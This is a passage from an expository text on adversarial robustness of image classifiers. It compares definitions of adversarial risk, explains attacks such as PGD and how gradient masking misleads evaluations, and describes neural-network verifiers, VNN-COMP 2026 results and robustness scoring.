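All three criteria are in use. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the prediction-change criterion to Szegedy and colleagues. They add that most work on training robust networks follows Mądry and colleagues, who compare the new prediction with the correct label of x. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) also uses the correct label of x. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error region because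 it is the only one of the three that guarantees the classifier gets x′ wrong.

### How the risks are related

At k = 0, x cannot change, so the prediction-change risk is zero for every classifier, and the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the ordinary error rate. At every k, the latter two risks include the images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, because the ball around x contains x itself.

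An image therefore passes the corrupted-instance test exactly when the classifier labels it correctly and it is locally robust. This gives a simple link between two of the risks:

corrupted-instance risk = prediction-change risk + Pr[f(x) is wrong and x is locally robust].

For example, suppose a network labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and is locally robust on 50 of those 90 and on 4 of the other 10. The prediction can change for 40 + 6 = 46 photographs, so the prediction-change risk is 46%. The corrupted-instance risk is 50%, because it also includes the 4 photographs that the network labels wrongly throughout the ball.

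The corrupted-instance and error-region risks have no such ordering. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) points out that either can be zero while the other is positive.

### Five cases

The criteria can give different results for handwritten digits, because a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. In the table, each arrow runs from the original image x to the changed image x′.

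| Case | Correct label | Prediction | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mistake: a right prediction becomes wrong | 3 → 3 | 3 → 8 | counts | counts | counts |
| A wrong prediction becomes right | 3 → 3 | 8 → 3 | counts | – | – |
| A wrong prediction stays wrong | 3 → 3 | 8 → 8 | – | counts | counts |
| The correct label changes and the prediction follows | 3 → 8 | 3 → 8 | counts | counts | – |
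| The correct label changes but the prediction stays | 3 → 8 | 3 → 3 | – | – | counts |

Most people use "adversarial example" to mean the ordinary mistake, and all three criteria give the same result for that case. They give different results for every other case in the table. When the correct label changes and the prediction changes to match it, the classifier is right, but the attack still counts as a success under two of the three criteria. When the prediction stays at 3 although the image now shows an 8, the classifier is wrong, but this does not count as an error under those same two criteria.

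The table describes one changed image at a time, but a risk depends on every image in the ball. If a network classifies a 3 as an 8 and a small change to the image corrects the prediction, the changed image is not a success under the corrupted-instance criterion. The original 3 still adds to the corrupted-instance risk, because the unchanged image is in the ball and the network misclassifies it.

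In two rarer patterns, the first prediction is wrong and the correct label also changes. Suppose a network reads a 3 as an 8, and the attacker then redraws it as a real 8. The prediction hasn't changed and is now correct, but it differs from the original's correct label, so only the corrupted-instance criterion counts this as a success. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) warn in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that an input counted this way need not be misclassified. If the prediction instead changes from 8 to 3 while the correct label changes from 3 to 8, the prediction-change and error-region criteria count it as a success, but the corrupted-instance criterion does not.

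### Two premises that make the criteria agree

Diochnos and colleagues name two premises under which the distinctions disappear. The first, initial correctness, is that the classifier labels x correctly, so f(x) = c(x). The second, truth proximity, is that every image close to x has the same correct label as x, so c(x′) = c(x). If both hold, f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label, and comparing f(x′) with any of them gives the same result.

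If truth proximity holds but initial correctness does not, the corrupted-instance and error-region criteria still agree, since c(x) and c(x′) are equal. Prediction change differs from them whenever a wrong prediction becomes right or stays wrong. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks differ by at most the ordinary error rate, because only images the classifier initially gets wrong contribute to the gap.

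If initial correctness holds but truth proximity does not, prediction change and corrupted instance still agree, but the error region differs from both in the two cases where the correct label changes. The gap between the corrupted-instance and error-region risks is at most the share of images whose ball contains a point with a different correct label, because the two conditions are the same for every other image.

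The three risks are therefore close when the classifier is accurate and k is small. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, rely on this when they describe the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice. That seems reasonable for a network with a 2% error rate, but less so for one that misclassifies a third of its images.

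Initial correctness is easy to check on a labelled test set. It is also easy to ensure by choosing photographs that meet it, as Ozbulak and colleagues did. Truth proximity is harder to establish because it concerns images that nobody has labelled. How often it holds depends on the data and on k.

### A perfect rule that looks fragile

A classifier that is always right satisfies initial correctness everywhere and has an empty error region, so its error-region risk is zero at every distance. Its prediction-change risk can still be large, because its prediction must change wherever the correct label changes.

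Diochnos and colleagues work this out for a monotone conjunction, one of the simplest kinds of rule. The input is a string of bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the rule answers "yes" only if all the bits on a certain list are 1. They measure distance by the number of flipped bits, not by the largest change to a pixel value.

Suppose the true rule lists 10 bits and the classifier has learned exactly that rule. How many bit flips does it take, on average, to change the classifier's prediction?

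If some of the ten bits are 0, the answer is "no", and the attacker has to flip each of those zeros. On average there are 10/2 = 5 of them. If all ten bits are 1, the answer is "yes" and a single flip changes it. This happens with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and adds one flip in a case that would otherwise have contributed none. So the average distance to a changed prediction, which Diochnos and colleagues call the prediction-change robustness, is

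10/2 + 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 5.001 flips.

The corrupted-instance figure is the same, because the classifier labels every original input correctly. The error-region robustness is infinite, because no number of flips produces an input that the classifier gets wrong. Ticking the missing boxes on the form changes the clerk's decision, but the clerk should approve the completed form.

Suppose a picture's correct label is "bright" if its average pixel value is at least 128 and "dark" otherwise, and a classifier applies exactly this rule. Raising every pixel of a flat grey picture from 125 to 128 changes the prediction from "dark" to "bright". The original picture therefore has an adversarial example at L-infinity distance 3 under the prediction-change definition, even though the classifier labels every picture correctly.

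### A constant answer that looks robust

A useless rule can have a lower corrupted-instance risk than the same conjunction, even when the conjunction is the true rule. Gourdeau (2023) proves this in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, a doctoral thesis, for a rule that always answers "no" and an attacker who may flip one bit. For a list of 10 bits, the conjunction answers "yes" in one of the 1,024 equally likely settings, and ten others are one flip away from that setting. A single flip can change the answer in all eleven, so the conjunction's risk is 11/1,024. The constant rule is wrong only when the correct answer is "yes", so its risk is 1/1,024.

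The difference grows as the attacker may flip more bits. The table below follows from the definitions.

| Flips allowed | True rule: prediction change and corrupted instance | True rule: error region | Always "no": prediction change | Always "no": corrupted instance | Always "no": error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 62.3% |
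| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 100% |

With five flips allowed, the true rule's corrupted-instance risk is more than 600 times that of a rule that ignores its input, but the true rule has the lower error-region risk.

The example somewhat favours the constant rule, because "no" is the correct answer 99.9% of the time. But the same thing happens with parity rules, where the answer is "yes" if the number of 1s on the list is odd and both answers are equally common. Flipping any bit changes the correct answer, so the true rule has a corrupted-instance risk of 100% at a single flip, while a constant answer has a risk of only 50%. Gourdeau observes that, in general, a classifier that minimises the corrupted-instance risk approaches a constant function as the allowed distance grows to cover the whole space, whereas one that minimises the error-region risk has to match the truth exactly.

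A realistic learning algorithm can end up close to the constant rule. Diochnos and colleagues tested an algorithm that starts with all 100 bits of the input on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a training example whose correct answer is "yes". If the true rule lists 20 bits, such examples occur about once in a million, and the algorithm saw only 7,232 examples. It therefore almost always kept all 100 bits and answered "no" to nearly every input, which is nearly always the correct answer.

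The learned rule had a robustness of about 50 flips, half the length of its list, under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance criteria. Under the error-region criterion it had a robustness of about 10, because the attacker only has to set the 20 bits that matter to 1, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the rule still outputs "no". The error-region criterion can therefore make a classifier look either more or less robust than the other two do. With another algorithm, whose learned lists were never longer than the true one, the three figures were much closer together.

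### "Constant" and "exact" in the ball

Gourdeau and colleagues call the corrupted-instance risk the "constant-in-the-ball" risk, which requires the classifier to give the correct label of x throughout the ball. They call the error-region risk the "exact-in-the-ball" risk, which requires the classifier to give each point in the ball that point's own correct label. A classifier that gives one wrong label throughout the ball fails the constant-in-the-ball test, so this criterion differs from prediction change, despite the word "constant".

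They see the "exact" version as being about how closely the classifier matches the truth, and the "constant" version as being about how sensitive its output is to corruption of the input. They prefer the exact version because they want an attacker's power to come from finding places where the classifier and the truth disagree.

This version has a practical drawback, which they acknowledge. Computing the error-region risk on a test set requires the correct label of every image in every ball, which is far more than anyone could label. The corrupted-instance risk requires only the classifier and one correct label per test image, which the test set already includes. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, say the error-region definition is typically not measurable for this reason, and use corrupted instance instead.

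The error-region criterion can also require knowledge that no amount of ordinary data provides. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the correct label is either always the first bit of the input or always the second, and the two bits are the same in every natural input. A learner can therefore label every natural input correctly without finding out which bit determines the label. But if an attacker flips one of the two bits, the two possible labeling rules give different answers. Whatever rule the learner chooses, its error-region risk is at least 50% under one of them.

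Diochnos and colleagues accept that researchers often lack correct labels for changed inputs. They answer that a definition differs from a way of estimating it, so the other criteria may be used to approximate the error region wherever the two premises hold.

Pang and colleagues make this kind of approximation precise for classifiers that output probabilities. Their "self-consistent" error compares the classifier's probabilities at x′ with the true probabilities at x′, whereas the usual robust error uses the true probabilities at x. They point out that outputting the true probabilities does not minimize the usual error. They cannot compute the self-consistent error directly on real data. But if the gap between probabilities is measured with a distance metric, the two errors differ by at most a constant C, the average amount by which the true probabilities vary within a ball.

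They tested this on an artificial problem where they knew the true probabilities and C was about 0.12. At first, training the network to reduce the usual error also reduced the self-consistent error. Once the usual error fell to about 0.12, the network had become smoother than the true probabilities, and the self-consistent error began to rise.

### Stricter definitions

Some papers add conditions so that fewer changes qualify. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) require not only that x′ is close to x, but also that the classifier labels x correctly, that x and x′ have the same correct label, and that the classifier labels x′ wrongly. The correct label comes from a reference classifier, such as human vision. Of the five cases in the table of digits, only the ordinary mistake meets all three added conditions. If the classifier was already wrong about x,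 they treat this as an ordinary error rather than an adversarial one.

They wanted to explain a supposed conflict between accuracy and robustness. If two images are close together but have different correct labels, a classifier that gets both right has to change its prediction somewhere between them. The prediction-change criterion counts this change against the classifier, but the strict definition does not. They prove that if the reference classifier is as accurate as the data allow, then minimising the ordinary risk plus any multiple of the strict adversarial risk also gives a classifier of the greatest possible accuracy. Without the condition that x and x′ share a correct label, the proof also needs truth proximity, the assumption that the reference never changes its label within a ball.

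The strict risk is of little use on its own, though. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has a strict risk of zero, because it gives x′ the same label as x. Suggala and colleagues avoid this problem by always adding the ordinary risk to the strict risk.

Other papers keep only some of these conditions. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, require an unchanged correct label and a wrong new prediction, but not a correct first prediction. Their definition therefore also covers changes that leave a wrong prediction wrong, including a change of zero. Mu and Lim require a correct first prediction but compare the new prediction with the correct label of x, so they also count cases where the correct label changes and the new prediction matches it.

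*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes changing the size of the ball rather than the label used for comparison. It describes problems where the best classifier for ordinary accuracy differs drastically from the best one for robustness, and argues that the robustness requirement should adapt to how far apart the classes are in the data. In principle, a ball that stops before the correct label changes would restore truth proximity, but choosing its size requires knowing where that change occurs.

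### For and against prediction change

Prediction change is the only one of the three criteria that needs no correct labels. Given x, x′ and k, a computer can check whether x′ is k-adversarial by comparing the pixel values and running the classifier twice. A program can also try to prove local robustness without a correct label. The criterion therefore applies to images that nobody has labelled, such as those a camera takes while a system is in use, and to images whose labels people disagree about.

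Local robustness can be proved first and the correct label brought in afterwards with little loss. Once a program has proved that a photograph is locally robust, it only has to compare f(x) with the label in the test set to determine whether the photograph also passes the corrupted-instance test. Wang and colleagues observe a similar division in the literature, where measures for a single image usually rely on prediction change, while measures of a whole classifier's accuracy under attack use corrupted instance.

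A weakness of prediction change is that it rewards stability even when the prediction is wrong. As Wang and colleagues note, a network that gives the same wrong answer to every input passes perfectly. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that always answers "cat" has a prediction-change risk of zero at every k and an error rate of 90%. Under the corrupted-instance criterion, its risk is also 90%. A local robustness figure is therefore of little use in judging a classifier's usefulness unless its ordinary accuracy is also reported.

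An attack that corrects a mistake also counts as a success under prediction change. This is harmless if one only wants to know whether the classifier is stable, and anyone who objects can leave out the images it gets wrong. A more serious problem is that the criterion penalises a classifier for changing its prediction when the correct label really changes. Adding the correct label of x to the criterion doesn't solve this. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that robust accuracy, the usual score, also measures stability rather than correctness, because it requires the classifier to predict the label of x throughout the ball.

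## Finding a label change, proving there is none, and scoring a classifier

One k-adversarial example disproves local robustness, and checking it takes one run of the classifier. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because testing even a million images leaves almost all of a photograph's ball untested. Researchers therefore use programs called attacks to look for a change of label, and programs called verifiers to try to prove that no change is possible.

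### Projected gradient descent

To find small pixel changes that bring the classifier closer to a different label, attacks increase a surrogate loss, a number that changes gradually with the pixel values and tends to be high when the classifier is wrong. The label itself can't guide the search because it stays the same over a whole region and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual surrogate loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

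Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the most common attack of this kind. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles!*, describe it as one of the de facto standard methods for evaluating robustness. Despite its name, it climbs:

1. Start from the original image x, with a change δ of zero. (Some versions start from a random point in the ball.)
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss.
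3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction, ignoring the size of the gradient and using only its sign.
4. Clip the result. Any pixel value that is now more than k from its original goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 255 goes back into range.
5. Run the classifier on the clipped image. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise return to the second step, until the budget of steps runs out.

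In symbols, with the limits at 0 and 255 left out, one step is

δ_new = clip(δ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(x + δ, y)), −k, k),

where L is the loss and y is the correct label. For an image that the classifier gets right, y is also the original prediction, so the attack looks for the same change of label whichever of the two it uses.

The four-pixel linear classifier from earlier illustrates the method. It gives (100, 50, 80, 90) a score of 28 and labels it A; a negative score would mean B. The search below uses k = 5, a step of 2 levels, and the gradient of the score instead of the gradient of a loss.

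| Step | Image after clipping | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (100, 50, 80, 90) | 28 | A |
| 1 | (98, 52, 78, 88) | 14 | A |
| 2 | (96, 54, 76, 86) | 0 | A, if ties go to A |
| 3 | (95, 55, 75, 85) | −7 | B |

The third step would have reached (94, 56, 74, 84), which is 6 levels from the original, so clipping moved every value back by one. For a linear classifier, a single step of size k, called the fast gradient sign method, is enough to reach the worst corner because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, and small steps let the attack adjust its direction.

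A surrogate loss doesn't always agree with the label. Suppose an attack on a photograph of a cat can choose between two changed images, for which the classifier gives these probabilities:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| Second image | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The first image has the higher cross-entropy, but the classifier still labels it as a cat, and only the second image changes the label. The last column gives a margin loss, which is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. It is positive exactly when the label is wrong. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss. Whichever loss an attack uses, it has to check the predicted label before counting a success.

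### Stopping early

Doldo and colleagues cite a long-standing recommendation to allow PGD at least 1,000 steps per image. Each step requires computing a gradient, so running 1,000 steps on every ImageNet test image takes as much computation as 100 rounds of training on the whole dataset. Most of that computation is wasted, for two reasons.

Successful attacks usually take only a few steps. On an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the median was three. On 12 networks trained to resist attacks, the median for images whose label changed was two or three. Yet Doldo and colleagues found that the PGD code in three popular software packages never checks for success between steps, so it always runs the full number of steps.

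Unsuccessful attacks often return to an image they have already reached. In the four-pixel example with k = 3, the second step ends at (97, 53, 77, 87), where every pixel is at its limit. The third step pushes outwards again, and clipping returns it to the same image. Each PGD step depends only on the current image, so once an image recurs, the attack can only repeat earlier images and can stop. In a network, the cycle may involve several images. For example, if the loss is highest at a point just outside the ball, the steps can alternate between two images on the surface, one on either side of that point.

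The fixed step size makes such repeats possible. With k = 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value far from 0 and 255 can only be in nine places: 8 below the original, 6 below, and so on up to 8 above. The number of images within reach is finite, so a search with no step limit must eventually repeat one. It could take an astronomical number of steps in principle, but in practice it often takes a few dozen. (These steps also keep every pixel value at a whole level, so rounding cannot undo the result.)

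On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD with a limit of 1,000 steps per image took 5,968,606 steps to attack the test set. It used nearly all of them on the 5,961 images whose label it never changed. Stopping each attack when PGD first repeated an image cut the total to 215,905 steps without changing which attacks succeeded. The reduction was over 90% for most of the 12 networks, but under 2% for two trained on CIFAR-100, where PGD rarely repeated an image within the limit.

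A cycle shows only that this particular search will never succeed. When Doldo and colleagues restarted from a random point after each cycle, within a budget of 500 steps, they changed the same small network's label for about 27 more images that had looked robust before the restarts.

### How weak attacks made defences look strong

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because it is easy to build a classifier on which a particular attack fails. For example, multiplying any network's raw scores by 1,000 before softmax doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so every predicted label and every adversarial example stays the same. But softmax gives the top class a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then exactly 0, so PGD stays where it started. A researcher who tested the network only with PGD would report near-perfect robustness.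 An attack that uses the raw scores, as Carlini and Wagner's does, would work as well as before.

Something similar happened with defensive distillation, an early defence that trains one network on the outputs of another and inflates the raw scores. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, list it among the defences that later work showed to be inadequate. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called the general problem "obfuscated gradients" and warned that it gives a false sense of security.

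One remedy is to attack without gradients. Kotyan and Vargas tried two evolutionary methods on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. These methods repeatedly alter a set of candidate images and keep the better ones. Both attacked the same networks under the same limits. The networks were ResNet, a common design, and CapsNet, a less common one. The table shows how often each method changed the label.

| Network and search method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
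|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, differential evolution | 5% | 23% | 53% | 82% |
| ResNet, CMA-ES | 33% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| CapsNet, differential evolution | 11% | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| CapsNet, CMA-ES | 13% | 34% | 72% | 97% |

At k = 10, CapsNet looks far more robust than ResNet when differential evolution searches for adversarial examples. CMA-ES, which is better at searching over thousands of pixel values at once, changes CapsNet's label for almost every picture and reverses the ranking. Differential evolution had missed most of these adversarial examples.

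Oe and colleagues' attack also uses no gradients. It first raises every pixel value by the full limit. It then picks a patch of neighbouring pixels of similar colour, switches the change there from an increase to a decrease or back, and keeps the switch unless the loss falls. The patches get smaller as the search continues. The researchers compared it with four similar attacks on a standard ResNet-50 with k = 4. The five attacks had success rates from 34% to 50% after 100 tries, and from 56% to 87% after 1,000. A test using only the weakest attack would therefore have suggested that the network withstands 44% of attacks at k = 4, although the strongest attack failed only 13% of the time.

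No single attack is best for every network. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size and uses momentum, is supposed to be stronger than the original. In Doldo and colleagues' tests it did somewhat better on the small CIFAR-10 network, leaving 58.4% of images correctly classified against 59.6% for PGD. On one CIFAR-100 network, however, it left 56.5% where PGD left 45.0%, so it missed adversarial examples for at least 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. These Auto-PGD results use only the cross-entropy loss, but the researchers saw little difference with another loss. It is therefore better to run several attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its ranking, does this by combining Auto-PGD with other attacks, including one that needs no gradients. Its scores are still upper estimates of robustness, since an image may have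 an adversarial example that every attack misses.

### Proving that the label cannot change

A verifier checks whether any point in the ball gets a different label. It usually treats the ball as a solid cube of real-valued images, so a proof that the label never changes also covers every image with whole-number pixel values, but a counterexample may have fractional ones.

Most exact methods exploit the structure of ReLU units, the standard building block of common networks, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Fixing which units are "on" and which are "off" makes the network linear, so finding the lowest score in the region where that pattern holds is a routine calculation. But the number of patterns doubles with every unit, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

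Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Bosman and colleagues recall. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but the problem is as hard as any other whose proposed solutions are easy to check. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

One benchmark in VNN-COMP, the yearly contest for verifiers, shows why verification is hard. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Edoardo Manino, who created the benchmark, starts with a 3-SAT puzzle, which asks whether the variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. He turns the puzzle into a small ReLU network with one input per variable. Half of the network computes whether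 the conditions hold, and the other half detects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. An input that gives the forbidden output exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to check. Since Reluplex, researchers have tested verification programs on ten properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 units and only five inputs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

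### Bound propagation

The fastest verifiers avoid listing the patterns by computing a lower bound on the score. If the lowest possible score for label A is above zero, the label can't change. A toy network with one pixel shows how this works. Let the pixel value x be 100 and k = 4, so x can be anything from 96 to 104. The network has two ReLU units,

a = max(0, x − 100) and b = max(0, x − 99),

and the score for label A is s = 3 + a − b.

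The simplest method computes a range of possible values at each operation. Here a lies between 0 and 4, and b between 0 and 5, so the score is at least 3 + 0 − 5 = −2. This bound is correct but doesn't rule out a negative score. It combines the lowest a with the highest b, which can't occur together because b reaches 5 only at x = 104, where a is 4.

The verifier can then divide the range at x = 100, where unit a switches on. Below 100, a is 0 and b is at most 1, so the score is at least 2. Above 100, both units are on, and the score is 3 + (x − 100) − (x − 99), which equals 2 for every x. Both parts are safe, so the whole range is safe. Linear bound propagation is based on keeping the formulas instead of only their ranges. Dividing the problem whenever the bound is too loose is called branch and bound.

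Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the contest combine the two. The number of divisions can become unmanageable in a large network, so much of the research tries to reduce it. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues speed up the process by using linear constraints to cut away parts of the region under study. Kaulen and colleagues report that the method shrank one family of problems, about controller stability, enough to cut the running time by more than half.

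A complete verifier always proves that the label can't change or finds a counterexample, if it has enough time and memory. An incomplete one may finish with "unknown", for example because it computes one set of bounds and never divides the problem. With a time limit, even a complete verifier can time out, which is not evidence either way.

### What verifiers managed in 2026

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a correct counterexample and none for a timeout. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels 15 correct ones. The main part of the 2026 contest had 3,373 problems, involving aircraft controllers and power grids as well as images.

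α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. The program combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound search and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 problems, about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

These totals make image classifiers look easier to verify than they are. One set of problems covers 200 CIFAR-100 pictures, with a time limit of 100 seconds each. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of them robust and found counterexamples for 33, leaving 40 undecided. The α,β-CROWN team had assembled the set and removed pictures that a simpler version of its method could verify, so the share proved robust is weak evidence about ordinary pictures.

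The entry called SuperSimple runs PGD and then a basic form of bound propagation, with no branching. On the same 200 images, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as the winner, but no proofs. Much of the effort in a modern verifier goes into the images where an attack fails.

Another benchmark, by Konstantin Kaulen, uses networks whose training was meant to make proofs easier. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The true robust accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly throughout the ball. It lies between the share proved robust and that share plus the share that timed out. The last column is calculated from the others.

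| CIFAR-10 network | k | Ordinary accuracy | Proved | Timed out | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

At k = 2, the narrower network has more proofs, but either network could be more robust. Most of the uncertainty comes from the wide network's 1,433 timeouts. For the contest, Kaulen chose 60 problems from these networks and two others, 36 of which had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

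Network size is another obstacle. The contest's two vision transformers are small versions of the networks used in many current systems, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The task is to determine whether their predicted label can change at k = 1.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

A mathematical proof is certain, but a verifier is a program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for one new tool, most likely because of a late bug that its developer has since fixed. Two established tools had 94 and 58, the winner had one, and Vibecheck had none. To catch false proofs, the contest includes problems in which the designers planted counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them.

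A subtler difficulty is that many verifiers treat networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, whereas computers round to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, often in a different order on different machines, so two machines can give different labels when the top scores are nearly tied, and neither is guaranteed to give the label that exact arithmetic would.

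Earlier contests allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that violated the constraints by a tiny amount. This effectively enlarged the ball, so one program could prove that the label never changes within the original ball while another "disproved" it with an image just outside, and the contest could count both as right.

The 2026 rules require the image to lie exactly within the limits. The organisers run the network on it with one fixed software version, and the counterexample is valid if the label changes. If the output misses a label change by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the image still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the image to overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because their reference software also rounds. At least one contestant, PyRAT, is meant to account for rounding errors in its proofs when it runs on an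 ordinary processor.

### One attack, several scores

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 images. An attack then changes the predicted label of 450 of those 900, and of 80 of the 100 it had mislabeled. Papers could report any of the following figures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images whose prediction changed | (450 + 80) / 1,000 | 53% |
| Attack success on correctly classified images | 450 / 900 | 50% |
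| Images with a wrong label after the attack | (450 + 100) / 1,000 | 55% |
| Robust accuracy | (900 − 450) / 1,000 | 45% |
| Robust accuracy among correctly classified images | (900 − 450) / 900 | 50% |

The first figure is based on the prediction-change criterion, regardless of the correct labels. The second excludes images that the classifier already got wrong. Oe and colleagues use the third, which counts ordinary mistakes as successes of the attack, so an attack that changes nothing would have a success rate of 10%. The third figure is 55% here if none of the 80 changes produces the correct label.

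Robust accuracy usually means 100% minus the third figure. Bosman and colleagues mention that some papers calculate it only among correctly classified images, which raises it from 45% to 50% without any change to the classifier. The term "adversarial accuracy" is more confusing, because Kotyan and Vargas use it for the attack's success rate, so a high value is bad for the classifier, whereas Bosman and colleagues use it for a measure of robustness.

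Robust accuracy depends on both how many images a classifier labels correctly and how many of those labels the attack fails to change. Another classifier might label 600 of the 1,000 images correctly, with the attack changing the labels of 150 of them. Its robust accuracy is also 45%, but the attack succeeds on 25% of its correctly classified images, compared with 50% for the first classifier. Comparing the two therefore requires their ordinary accuracy as well.

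All these figures depend on the attack. A stronger attack that keeps the successes already found could raise the first three and lower the last two, but not the reverse. Suppose a verifier checks the 450 images that survived the attack, proves 400 of them robust and times out on the other 50. The robust accuracy is then between 40% and 45%.

### Why one value of k is not enough

Scoring networks at a single value of k does not show how far each image is from a change of label, and which of two networks looks more robust can depend on the value chosen.

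Bosman and colleagues found a clear case among their networks for handwritten digits. The table gives the robust accuracy of two of these networks on the training images they classified correctly.

| Network | ε = 0.012 (about 3 levels) | ε = 0.04 (about 10 levels) |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

At 3 levels the first network looks better, and at 10 levels the second does. The second network has a few very fragile digits, but its typical digit withstands a larger change than that of any other network tested. Which network is preferable depends on how large a change the user expects, so the choice of k in a benchmark determines which one ranks higher.

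To get the full distribution for a network, Bosman and colleagues searched a grid of 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399 for the largest safe ε for each digit. Their form of binary search runs two checks at once, because one may finish quickly while the other is still running. If a digit turns out to be robust at a larger ε, for instance, the check at a smaller one can be stopped. The search took an average of about 12 checks and three and a half hours of processor time per digit.

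The method works less well where it would be most useful. For a simple CIFAR-10 network, the verifier couldn't complete a single check for 30% of the test images. After the researchers trained the network on images altered by PGD, a standard way to make it more robust, that share rose to 62%. For a traffic-sign network with the same design, the same training widened the average gap between the largest ε proved safe and the smallest ε with a known adversarial example. The gap grew from 0.010 to 0.029, or from about 3 levels to 7. The hardest checks are those close to the point where the label starts to change, and they determine the distribution.

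Testing a few limits takes less computation. Kotyan and Vargas propose 1, 3, 5 and 10 levels, and would call a classifier "1-threshold-safe" if the attack never succeeds at 1 level. In their results, the ranking of CapsNet and ResNet depends on the limit. With the stronger of their two search methods, the attack succeeds on 34% of pictures for CapsNet and 71% for ResNet at 3 levels, but on 97% and 83% at 10 levels. Each test used only 100 pictures, so the smaller differences in their results may be chance, but these two are probably too large for that. "Safe" is too strong a word, because the attack may miss a label change that exists within the limit.

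### Scores at the usual limits

RobustBench uses k = 8 for CIFAR-10 and k = 4 for ImageNet. In 2025, Doldo and colleagues ran PGD at these limits on several RobustBench models. Three CIFAR-10 networks had ordinary accuracies of 84% to 92% and robust accuracies of 59% to 62%. For five ImageNet networks, the ranges were 73% to 81% and 43% to 68%. These results are for a selection of good models and are not the highest robust accuracies reported.

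These scores are also upper estimates. RobustBench's larger collection of attacks gave figures within 3 percentage points of them for the CIFAR-10 networks, and within 1 point for all but one of the ImageNet networks. The ImageNet scores can't be compared directly with the CIFAR-10 scores, because the distance limit is half as large and the network chooses among 1,000 classes instead of ten.

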